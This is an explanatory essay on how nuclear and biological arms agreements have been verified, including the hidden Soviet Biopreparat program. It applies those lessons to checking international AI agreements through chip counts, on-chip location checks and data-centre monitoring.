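# Hidden AI programs: what Biopreparat and nuclear verification teach about checking AI agreements

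## How nuclear agreements are verified and what inspectors missed

If states agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence, each will want to know whether the others are complying and whether a rival government or laboratory is hiding a stronger system. Nuclear inspections offer evidence about how well anyone could find out, and so does the Soviet biological weapons program, which grew behind a civilian agency called Biopreparat. Most of the basic ideas about verification come from the nuclear case.

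Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It usually starts with the party's own report. A declared site is a facility the party has reported under the agreement, and an undeclared site is one it should have reported but did not. At a declared site, an inspector compares a list with what is in the building. To find an undeclared site, someone has to search a country for something its government is hiding, and for roughly two decades nuclear inspectors had almost no means of doing that.

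Nuclear verification happens in two settings that people writing about AI tend to confuse, as Panda and James McKeon point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). In one, an international agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. In the other, the parties to an arms agreement check whether each is staying within limits that both accepted. A country with only power reactors has, in principle, no weapons to hide, whereas the United States and Russia want to show how many weapons they have without revealing much else. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the need to protect weapons information as a key reason why checking arms limits is much more complex.

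### Counting nuclear material

The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is getting uranium or plutonium of a kind that can explode. Design and assembly are simple by comparison, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The material is rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track, but it is also dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, and reactors make plutonium as a by-product.

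The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). "Safeguards" is the agency's term for verification. Each state first reports its facilities that hold nuclear material, with exceptions such as uranium mines, and requires their operators to keep records of the material they hold, receive and send out. It also gives the agency floor plans, which inspectors compare with the buildings during and after construction.

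Then inspectors visit, typically every one, three or twelve months. The interval depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon, because inspectors want to notice a loss before then. They count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact, the last count of the material behind it still holds. When figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. If a case is serious enough, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, where other states decide what to do.

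Inspectors cannot precisely measure every container in a large store. Quick, rough checks on many containers will catch a state that empties a few. Taking a little from each of many containers is harder to detect, so inspectors also measure a random sample carefully. If a state has taken material from one container in twenty, an inspector who measures n of them at random will miss every affected container with a probability of about 0.95 to the power n. So 45 measurements give a 90 percent chance of catching at least one, and 59 give 95 percent, however large the store, provided each measurement is precise enough to reveal the loss. Baker puts the agency's target at 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material.

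The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think a weapon could need only an eighth to a half as much. The whole operation cost about $150 million in 2022, which is fairly cheap by the standards of military budgets. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

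### Missiles, satellites and resident inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied entirely on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and other instruments that each state operated itself. Moscow had refused inspections because it feared espionage. But both sides promised not to interfere with each other's instruments, a concession that made a form of spying legitimate.

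Satellites can count silos but are much less useful for showing what is inside a missile or a factory. From the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 onward, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) added data exchanges and on-site inspections. Each side gave the other a list of its treaty-limited weapons, with their types and locations, and updated it as weapons were moved or scrapped. Each then sent inspectors to some of the listed sites, often at short notice, under quotas that ranged from 10 to 28 inspections a year.

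The detailed list is useful even when the government lies in it, because a rival can sometimes prove the lie by visiting a single base and checking the number reported for it. If the government reported only a national total, the rival would need to know about most of its bases to prove the total false.

At a few factories, inspectors stayed for years. Thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They worked outside the perimeter, using a monitored fence and, when necessary, an X-ray scanner for large objects leaving the plant. Such arrangements are forms of managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, was the first to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile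 directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Hosts could put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying their shape.

All of these visits were to declared sites. If either side had kept a secret missile base, the other would have had to find it with satellites and spies.

### Sensors for nuclear tests

Nuclear explosions can be detected from far away. They send shock waves through rock and sound through water and air, and some release radioactive particles that drift with the wind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for a worldwide network to detect all four signals. Analysts locate a blast from its shock waves much as they would locate an earthquake, and they estimate roughly where particles came from by running a wind model backwards.

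The treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but the CTBTO already operates its monitoring network. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By then, 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified. The CTBTO has no right to send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

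### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's inspectors checked the sites it had declared. Iraq ran its weapons program at undeclared sites, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, and came close to producing a weapon. In 1991 the outside world learned how close, but only because a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

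The inspectors' agreements gave them the job of checking declared material and very little authority to look elsewhere, so what they missed was not due to carelessness. It is less certain why negotiators left this gap. Baker collects several explanations from specialists, most of them offered with little evidence: negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, that no government would give inspectors free access to the whole country, and that the agency had no good way of searching in any case. The belief about intelligence agencies was wrong in Iraq's case. The other beliefs may have been reasonable around 1970 and later become outdated.

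Mayhew and colleagues describe the gap as one between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Safeguards had tested correctness well.

After 1991 the agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for stray particles of nuclear material. In 1997 its governing board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its original agreement. A state under the protocol must also report places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. Governments previously broke no rule by keeping quiet about such a workshop, but a government that does so under the protocol suggests it has something to hide. Inspectors may visit the reported places at 24 hours' notice. They may also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, although a state that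 cannot let them in may offer a neighboring location or some other means instead.

Even with the protocol, the agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to learn where to look. These tips are voluntary, and Baker considers them irreplaceable. Each country also has to ratify the protocol separately. Over half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted it, but many have not.

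### A clean record, and how far to trust it

Baker reviewed the history of all three systems and found no known major failure in the strongest version of each, namely safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the US-Russian treaties with lists and inspections, and the global sensor network. Weaker earlier versions did fail. Under comprehensive safeguards alone, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the agency did not notice. But no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those safeguards, which suggests that would-be cheats took the accounting seriously and avoided the facilities it covered. This record makes Baker cautiously optimistic about AI treaties.

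But such a record cannot include cheating that nobody ever found. A system that missed every violation would have no known failures, just like one that caught them all, unless the truth came out some other way, as it did in Iraq through a war. Comprehensive safeguards would have looked sound in the same count in 1990 too, because nobody then knew of a treaty member's secret program that had got far.

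Baker acknowledges this problem and offers a partial answer. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about the weapons, so successful programs tend to surface. Changes of government expose others, as happened in South Africa. This argument seems right for finished arsenals, with the exceptions of Israel and South Africa, which were slow to announce theirs. It is weaker for a program that stops halfway or a small breach of a numerical limit.

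Baker also knows of at most a few serious attempts against any of the strong systems. A system that caught only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The one real case for the Additional Protocol is Iran, where inspectors sampled three suspect sites and found processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. This was a partial success, though Iran's limited cooperation kept the details hidden. The agency was cautious in its own findings for 2021, and had not finished judging whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

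The arms-limit treaties also provide little evidence. The most serious allegation came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as adequate detection, mostly by national technical means, but the timing could also support a less favorable judgment.

The evidence is strongest for the sensor network, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But North Korea wanted the world to notice those explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. China called the charge groundless. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak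 for the network's data to establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a US National Academies estimate that decoupling an explosion by setting it off in a hard-rock cavity cuts its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, far below what the network can identify worldwide, although instruments can do much better around known test sites. In September 2026 the US government set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The 2020 event can't yet be counted in either column of Baker's tally.

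### What access gives away

More access gives inspectors better evidence, but arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states limit it because an inspection that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Daley summarizes their argument in *Proving the Negative* (2026). An inspector who confirms the number of missiles at a base also learns where they are and perhaps how to destroy them. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and for many weapons no level of openness meets both conditions. The problem is worst when outside observation is not enough and inspectors would have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Coe and Vaynman consider this a main reason arms control is so rare.

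A clause in START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty, let either side suspend nearly the whole verification system in a crisis to scatter its nuclear forces. Mobile missiles survive by being hard to find, and neither government would give up that protection in exchange for reassurance.

Still, the trade-off can change. Moscow refused to admit inspectors in 1972, but by the late 1980s it let American inspectors live next to a missile plant. Politics contributed more to this change than any new instrument did. Engineering can also help. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on "information barriers", equipment that would confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium without showing the inspector the sensitive measurements. They never fully settled how an inspector could trust the equipment, and political interest then ran out.

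Even after governments agree to allow inspections, they have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963, Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including inspection procedures, but the gap in numbers mattered. Seismology alone could not settle it, because each government was weighing how much uncertainty it could accept against how much spying it would tolerate. The talks for a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

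Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification politics, in which judging verification "adequate" is always partly a political decision. Decoupling, a real technique, also figured in those arguments. Opponents of a full ban could assume the conditions most favorable to a cheat and call any remaining risk unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be to carry out and the consequences of being caught. Better seismology could narrow that disagreement but not settle it.

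### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Verification ended before the treaty did. The two countries made eighteen inspection visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

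US officials continued to judge Russian compliance from a distance. They concluded that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* treats this as evidence of how capable national technical means can be. The conclusion also shows their limits, since inspectors at missile bases used to settle questions like whether Russia had slightly exceeded the cap.

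Nothing has replaced New START. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits informally for a year, without verification, but Washington never formally replied. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that President Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will tour one another's territory any time soon, and one of its analysts has proposed using a system of agreed remote sensing instead.

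On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and laid out no steps toward limits on their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may or may not be a signal.

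## How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat and how it was found out

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons program more easily than Iraq could hide its nuclear program, because Iraq had inspectors visiting the buildings next door and the Soviet Union had none. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring disease agents and toxins as weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of breaking the treaty could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

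Britain's original draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to slides on the Soviet program's history from CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and later invited senior Soviet officials to see its converted facilities, but they were dismissive.

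In 1971, while the treaty was still being negotiated, the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a large new weapons program. Prominent biologists had promised that modern genetics would produce better weapons, though CISSM's slides suggest that they mainly wanted money for their field. The American withdrawal also offered a chance to get ahead. Until mid-1971, US double agents were falsely telling Moscow that the United States had kept a secret program. No available Politburo document mentions this claim, so it may not have influenced the decision.

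### The civilian cover

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, officially as a civilian enterprise under the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. But the Ministry of Defense funded it, supplied most of its staff and was the only customer for its weapons work. Many of its facilities also made real medicines and veterinary products, some of them for export. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director whose account appears in NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the civilian cover also let Biopreparat do genetic research and deal with Western scientists without attracting much suspicion.

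Much of biology is dual-use, which makes this kind of disguise easier. A plant that makes vaccines or animal feed, for example, has much of the equipment that a weapons plant needs. Satellites could count missile silos, but they were little help in identifying bioweapons plants. Smithson explains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that even at one of the largest production sites, in Kazakhstan, the outside of the buildings gave little sign of what they held.

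Most employees did not know much either. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, describes four levels of clearance. Newcomers thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. At the second level, officials told them that the work was a defense against an aggressive American program. Scientists learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and at the fourth they heard about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. According to CISSM's slides, which list three levels instead of four, only 30 of the 4,200 employees at one institute had clearance for the offensive work.

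Many of the others guessed from the guards around nearby buildings and the odd rule against talking to colleagues in the next laboratory. But they had no free press or independent legislature to tell, the KGB watched them constantly, and they expected severe punishment if they tried to leave. This kind of secrecy could work even if tens of thousands of people suspected the truth, as long as they could not prove it to anyone who could act on it.

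Smithson puts the whole program at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, and most of the rest for the defense and agriculture ministries. Much of what outsiders know about the program's size comes from Alibek. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much it produced or could produce, although Western visitors to the plants were later astonished by their capacity. CISSM's slides also reject his account of a long-range missile built to carry the weapons, which he had not mentioned in his debriefings. Despite these doubts, nobody now disputes that the program existed and was enormous.

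### From Sverdlovsk to the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk after someone failed to replace a ventilation filter. At least 77 people fell ill and 66 to 68 died, according to NTI. Within days officials told local doctors that the cause was contaminated meat. They moved the patients to a military hospital and kept families away from the funerals.

There was early evidence against the meat story. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had reports from four Soviet sources, including a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit infection from food. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the Convention and destroying détente. As late as 1988 a Soviet official was still presenting the meat story to audiences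 in Geneva and the United States. The argument lasted until 1992, when Russia let in a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson, who interviewed survivors and traced the outbreak to the military site. The question had stayed open for thirteen years, even though the accident killed dozens of people in a large city, because no one had the right to inspect the site.

US intelligence agencies had other clues and often misread them. Analysts had aerial photographs of the program's island test site from 1957, but a 1965 report did not label it a biological test site, partly because its layout differed from that of American sites. By the 1980s the agencies had identified at least seven military facilities and the council that supervised the work, but many officials still discounted the reports. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, complained that the estimates "went beyond the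 evidence too many times", as Smithson recounts. American and British officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

MacEachin's complaint was reasonable, even though the estimates turned out to be broadly right. The evidence behind them was thin, so it was hard to tell whether they were correct until better evidence arrived.

In October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was an inside source, a person from within a program who reveals it, such as a defector or whistleblower. His account finally persuaded British and American leaders that the Soviet Union had a hidden biological weapons program, and they protested to Moscow in May 1990, at first in private.

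Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, answered that he did not know but would find out, and then denied everything. It remains unclear how much he knew about the program when he denied it. According to NTI, the military resisted his efforts to close it. But Smithson reports that he had approved a five-year plan for the program in 1987 and ordered weapons work to resume once foreign visitors had left. The foreign ministry had not been given the full facts. When Alibek brought over the official reply to the protest, deputy foreign minister Victor Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

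Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had seen much more of the organization than Pasechnik, but his debriefers were slow to understand him. One military scientist called his description of the most advanced work "sheer fantasy". The debriefers' attitudes changed only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. Another Soviet scientist, Serguei Popov, had been in America for eight years before intelligence officials questioned him.

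### Inside the buildings

In 1990, under pressure over Pasechnik's account, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit. The governments then had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit, and the team's size and vaccinations. The Soviet side used the time this took to clean up, and staff memorized cover stories.

The team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At one, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories by citing quarantine rules that the visitors considered spurious. At another, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials promptly contradicted them. The visitors could not study documents, and the two sides argued over taking samples. The visitors still saw much that did not fit their hosts' account, including test chambers that the hosts passed off as agricultural equipment and safety precautions far stricter than the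 described work required.

In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It found the decaying remains of the biological weapons program that the United States had abandoned in 1969, and declared that the Americans were keeping them in reserve. The Soviet Union collapsed before the team got home. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected.

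"Any site" proved hard to define. The Western teams were entitled to four visits in the first round, which they made in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of the four plants shared their grounds with other organizations that worried the visitors. Russia insisted on legal boundaries, so a building a short walk away could count as a separate site, and the visitors could enter it only by giving up a visit to another site. The short notice of 24 hours did not help much, because these were government facilities that had long been prepared for visits.

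Russia also demanded equal visits in return when Britain and the United States wanted to investigate a suspected violation. This drew attention away from its own conduct and gave it a chance to make counter-accusations. In early 1994 Russian teams visited two sites of the drug company Pfizer and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States, and then a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. The episode alarmed the American drug industry for years.

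The Liverpool company had a much easier time. Government advisers helped it handle the Russian requests, and it showed that it had done nothing forbidden. Managed access can evidently work when the host wants to be believed. In Russia, the same limits on access made matters worse, because visitors who already distrusted their hosts took each restriction as further evidence of something to hide.

Russia never opened the military laboratories at the center of the program to visitors. Its negotiators wanted to settle definitions and detailed rules first, and to get access to American military laboratories overseas. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister sent the US government a letter about the process, but he got no answer and no more visits took place.

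By then the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places he knew and led to the dismantling of some equipment. They had not produced any conclusive proof or established what Russia was still doing. Smithson faults the US and British governments for not pressing Russia hard enough to close the program after they had seen so much. Both governments had other business with Russia in those years, much of it more likely to succeed. Russia says it has no biological weapons. In 2025 the US government concluded that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from the Soviet program.

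### Two mistakes about Iraq

Iraq's biological weapons program employed only about 500 people. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission, UNSCOM, investigated it with far greater powers of inspection than the visitors to Russia had. UNSCOM needed those powers because prewar intelligence had been poor. Coalition aircraft had bombed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program, and they had not bombed its main production plant, Al Hakam, because analysts had not identified it.

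Some inspectors suspected from their first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. They kept returning, and they met with American photo analysts to explain why buildings seen from the air did not match what they had found on the ground. In 1995 their evidence forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. Smithson thinks this refutes the common belief that biological inspections cannot work. The inspectors got some help from Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had directed the program and defected to Jordan in August 1995 with some of its secrets, but they had recognized the deception years earlier.

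In 2002, four years after those inspections ended, a US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's program was active again and larger than before the war. Its claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories was based on the account of one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell emphasized the laboratories when he argued for war at the United Nations in February 2003. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no active program and no credible evidence of the laboratories.

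Western governments doubted Pasechnik, whose warning about the Soviet Union was true, and acted on Curveball's false claims about Iraq. Both men were defectors describing secret laboratories, and their stories alone would not have shown which one to believe. British and American experts visited the institutes Pasechnik had described and found that his account was accurate. By the time the 2002 estimate was written, nobody had checked Curveball's claims this way.

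### Would inspections have caught it?

According to CISSM's slides, the Soviet case shows that without verification, a state could successfully cheat on the Convention for 18 years. Other specialists doubt that inspectors would have changed much. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* a growing view among some of them that true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is so thoroughly dual-use.

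The visits of 1991 to 1994 give this second view some support. The teams were inside the right buildings, with a defector's description to guide them, and still came away without proof. But the visits were a poor test of inspection, because the teams had no full Soviet declaration to check, little time and hardly any access to records. They could still tell that some buildings did not suit their stated purpose, but they could not establish exactly what had happened there without documents, samples or staff who were free to talk. In Iraq, UNSCOM had years to press for such evidence and got much further, though on terms that only a defeated country would accept.

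It is unclear what routine inspections would have achieved if the Convention had included them from 1975. The January 1991 team chose its four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well. Ordinary inspectors would have started from a list supplied by Moscow, and the nuclear record suggests that a cheating government keeps its forbidden work away from listed sites. But Biopreparat depended on operating openly as a civilian enterprise. Moscow would have had difficulty leaving its plants off a list of large biological facilities, and including them would have risked exposure. Inspections might have deprived the Soviet Union of its best disguise and forced it into a smaller or more expensive program, even if inspectors never caught it.

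### Still no inspectors

Governments did try to add verification to the Convention. A group of experts assessed 21 possible measures between 1991 and 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). After six years, the draft still had more than a thousand passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The chairman offered a compromise text, and in mid-2001 the United States rejected it as ineffective. The US government also worried about exposing its biodefense work, and American companies worried about losing trade secrets. These objections are compatible, because an inspection can be too weak to catch a determined cheat and still reveal enough to hurt an honest company.

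The Convention still has no formal verification arrangements, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its members set up a working group in 2022 that put the subject back on the agenda. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on nearly all of the text about what future discussions of verification might cover, though the United States had raised questions that week about the words "legally-binding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

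In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". By that December, Fluegel had found no further action on the proposal and no expert who thought AI tools alone could close the verification gap.

Software could help analysts search public records for oddities, such as a busy laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. But it could not give anyone the right to enter that laboratory, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out. Its data would also be uneven. The Convention asks its members for voluntary annual reports on their biological activities, and of the 113 that submitted one for 2025, 74 kept theirs restricted. A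 system that relied on public reports would therefore subject the most open countries to the most scrutiny.

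## Checking an AI agreement between states: chip counts, on-chip mechanisms and inspections

Daley works from a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It would set a threshold for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, which is the long calculation that produces an AI model. A run above the threshold would be legal only if the state declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for managed access when it found a discrepancy.

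Such an agreement would warn each side of what the other was building without stopping either from building it. Daley finds this plausible only if neither government expects a short lead to become permanent. Otherwise the leading country has little reason to take part, and even thorough verification won't change that. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate.

### Between missile silos and biotechnology

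Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley uses, ask how easily outsiders can tell forbidden uses of a weapons technology from permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are at one extreme, and biotechnology, with its dual-use equipment, is at the other.

A cluster of thousands of advanced AI chips is an industrial plant that needs a lot of power and cooling, so finding one is a bit like finding a missile silo. But the same cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs, so working out what it is doing is more like inspecting a vaccine plant.

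Drawing on the nuclear record, Baker argued in 2023 that the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying rules on very large training runs are secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and that states could reduce each to a level that nuclear agreements coped with. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing the data and software on them. States would also have to set up an early, incomplete verification system with enough legal flexibility to close its gaps quickly when the political will appears. Nuclear safeguards grew in this way, starting with research reactors and only later covering all of a state's declared facilities.

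Baker calls these preparations "tall orders". For each obstacle, Baker points to some nuclear verification system that coped with one at least as bad, but this does not show that a single AI verification system could cope with all of them together. The examples are also all nuclear, so they leave out biology, the harder case in Vaynman and Volpe's comparison, where governments never agreed on verification.

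### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what the state says it is, and that no undeclared computing is happening in known or hidden data centers. Both tasks rely on compute accounting, which means tracking how many AI chips exist, where they are and what computations they have done.

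Ideally, the count would begin at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because there are so few producers, inspectors could record each new chip and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data center. Governments would have to declare the chips they already had.

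In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips, as they do with nuclear material. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one gap. If only 0.2 percent are missing, or 10,000 out of 5 million, inspectors need about 1,500 checks for the same chance, which is still manageable. But these checks can't reveal chips that the state never declared.

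Accounting for how chips are used is more demanding. A data center would log its chips' work, and a verifier would check the log, partly by re-running samples on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder would be too few for a forbidden run. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a training run gets 40 percent of that speed. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours. A country with a million such chips has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out one such run.

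### Chips that have already gone missing

US export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

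Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged the smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

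An agreement would face a somewhat different problem. China never accepted the American controls, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal there. A treaty would require Beijing to declare them, but if it left some out, American sales records would not show where they were. Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips would fill 29 clusters of 10,000.

The world's stock of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If states tracked all new chips, the missing older chips would become a smaller share of the total, but they could still be enough for a run above a fixed threshold.

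### What chips and sensors can report

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into an AI chip that reports or limits the chip's location or use. Location is easier to check than use. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server.

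In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that developers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only when a chip is connected, so it cannot detect a theft during shipping, and it depends on the security of the keys and servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

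Reports of how chips are used would be more valuable, but the technology is further from ready. Baker and colleagues think on-chip records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But each government would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, which would be hard for the Chinese government if the designer were American.

External devices avoid some of this difficulty, because both sides could examine them and attach them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world as evidence of what the clusters did. Scher and Thiergart favor restricting the traffic. If small groups of chips had fast connections among themselves and slow ones to everything else, operators could still use them to answer users' questions but could not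 efficiently combine them for a large training run.

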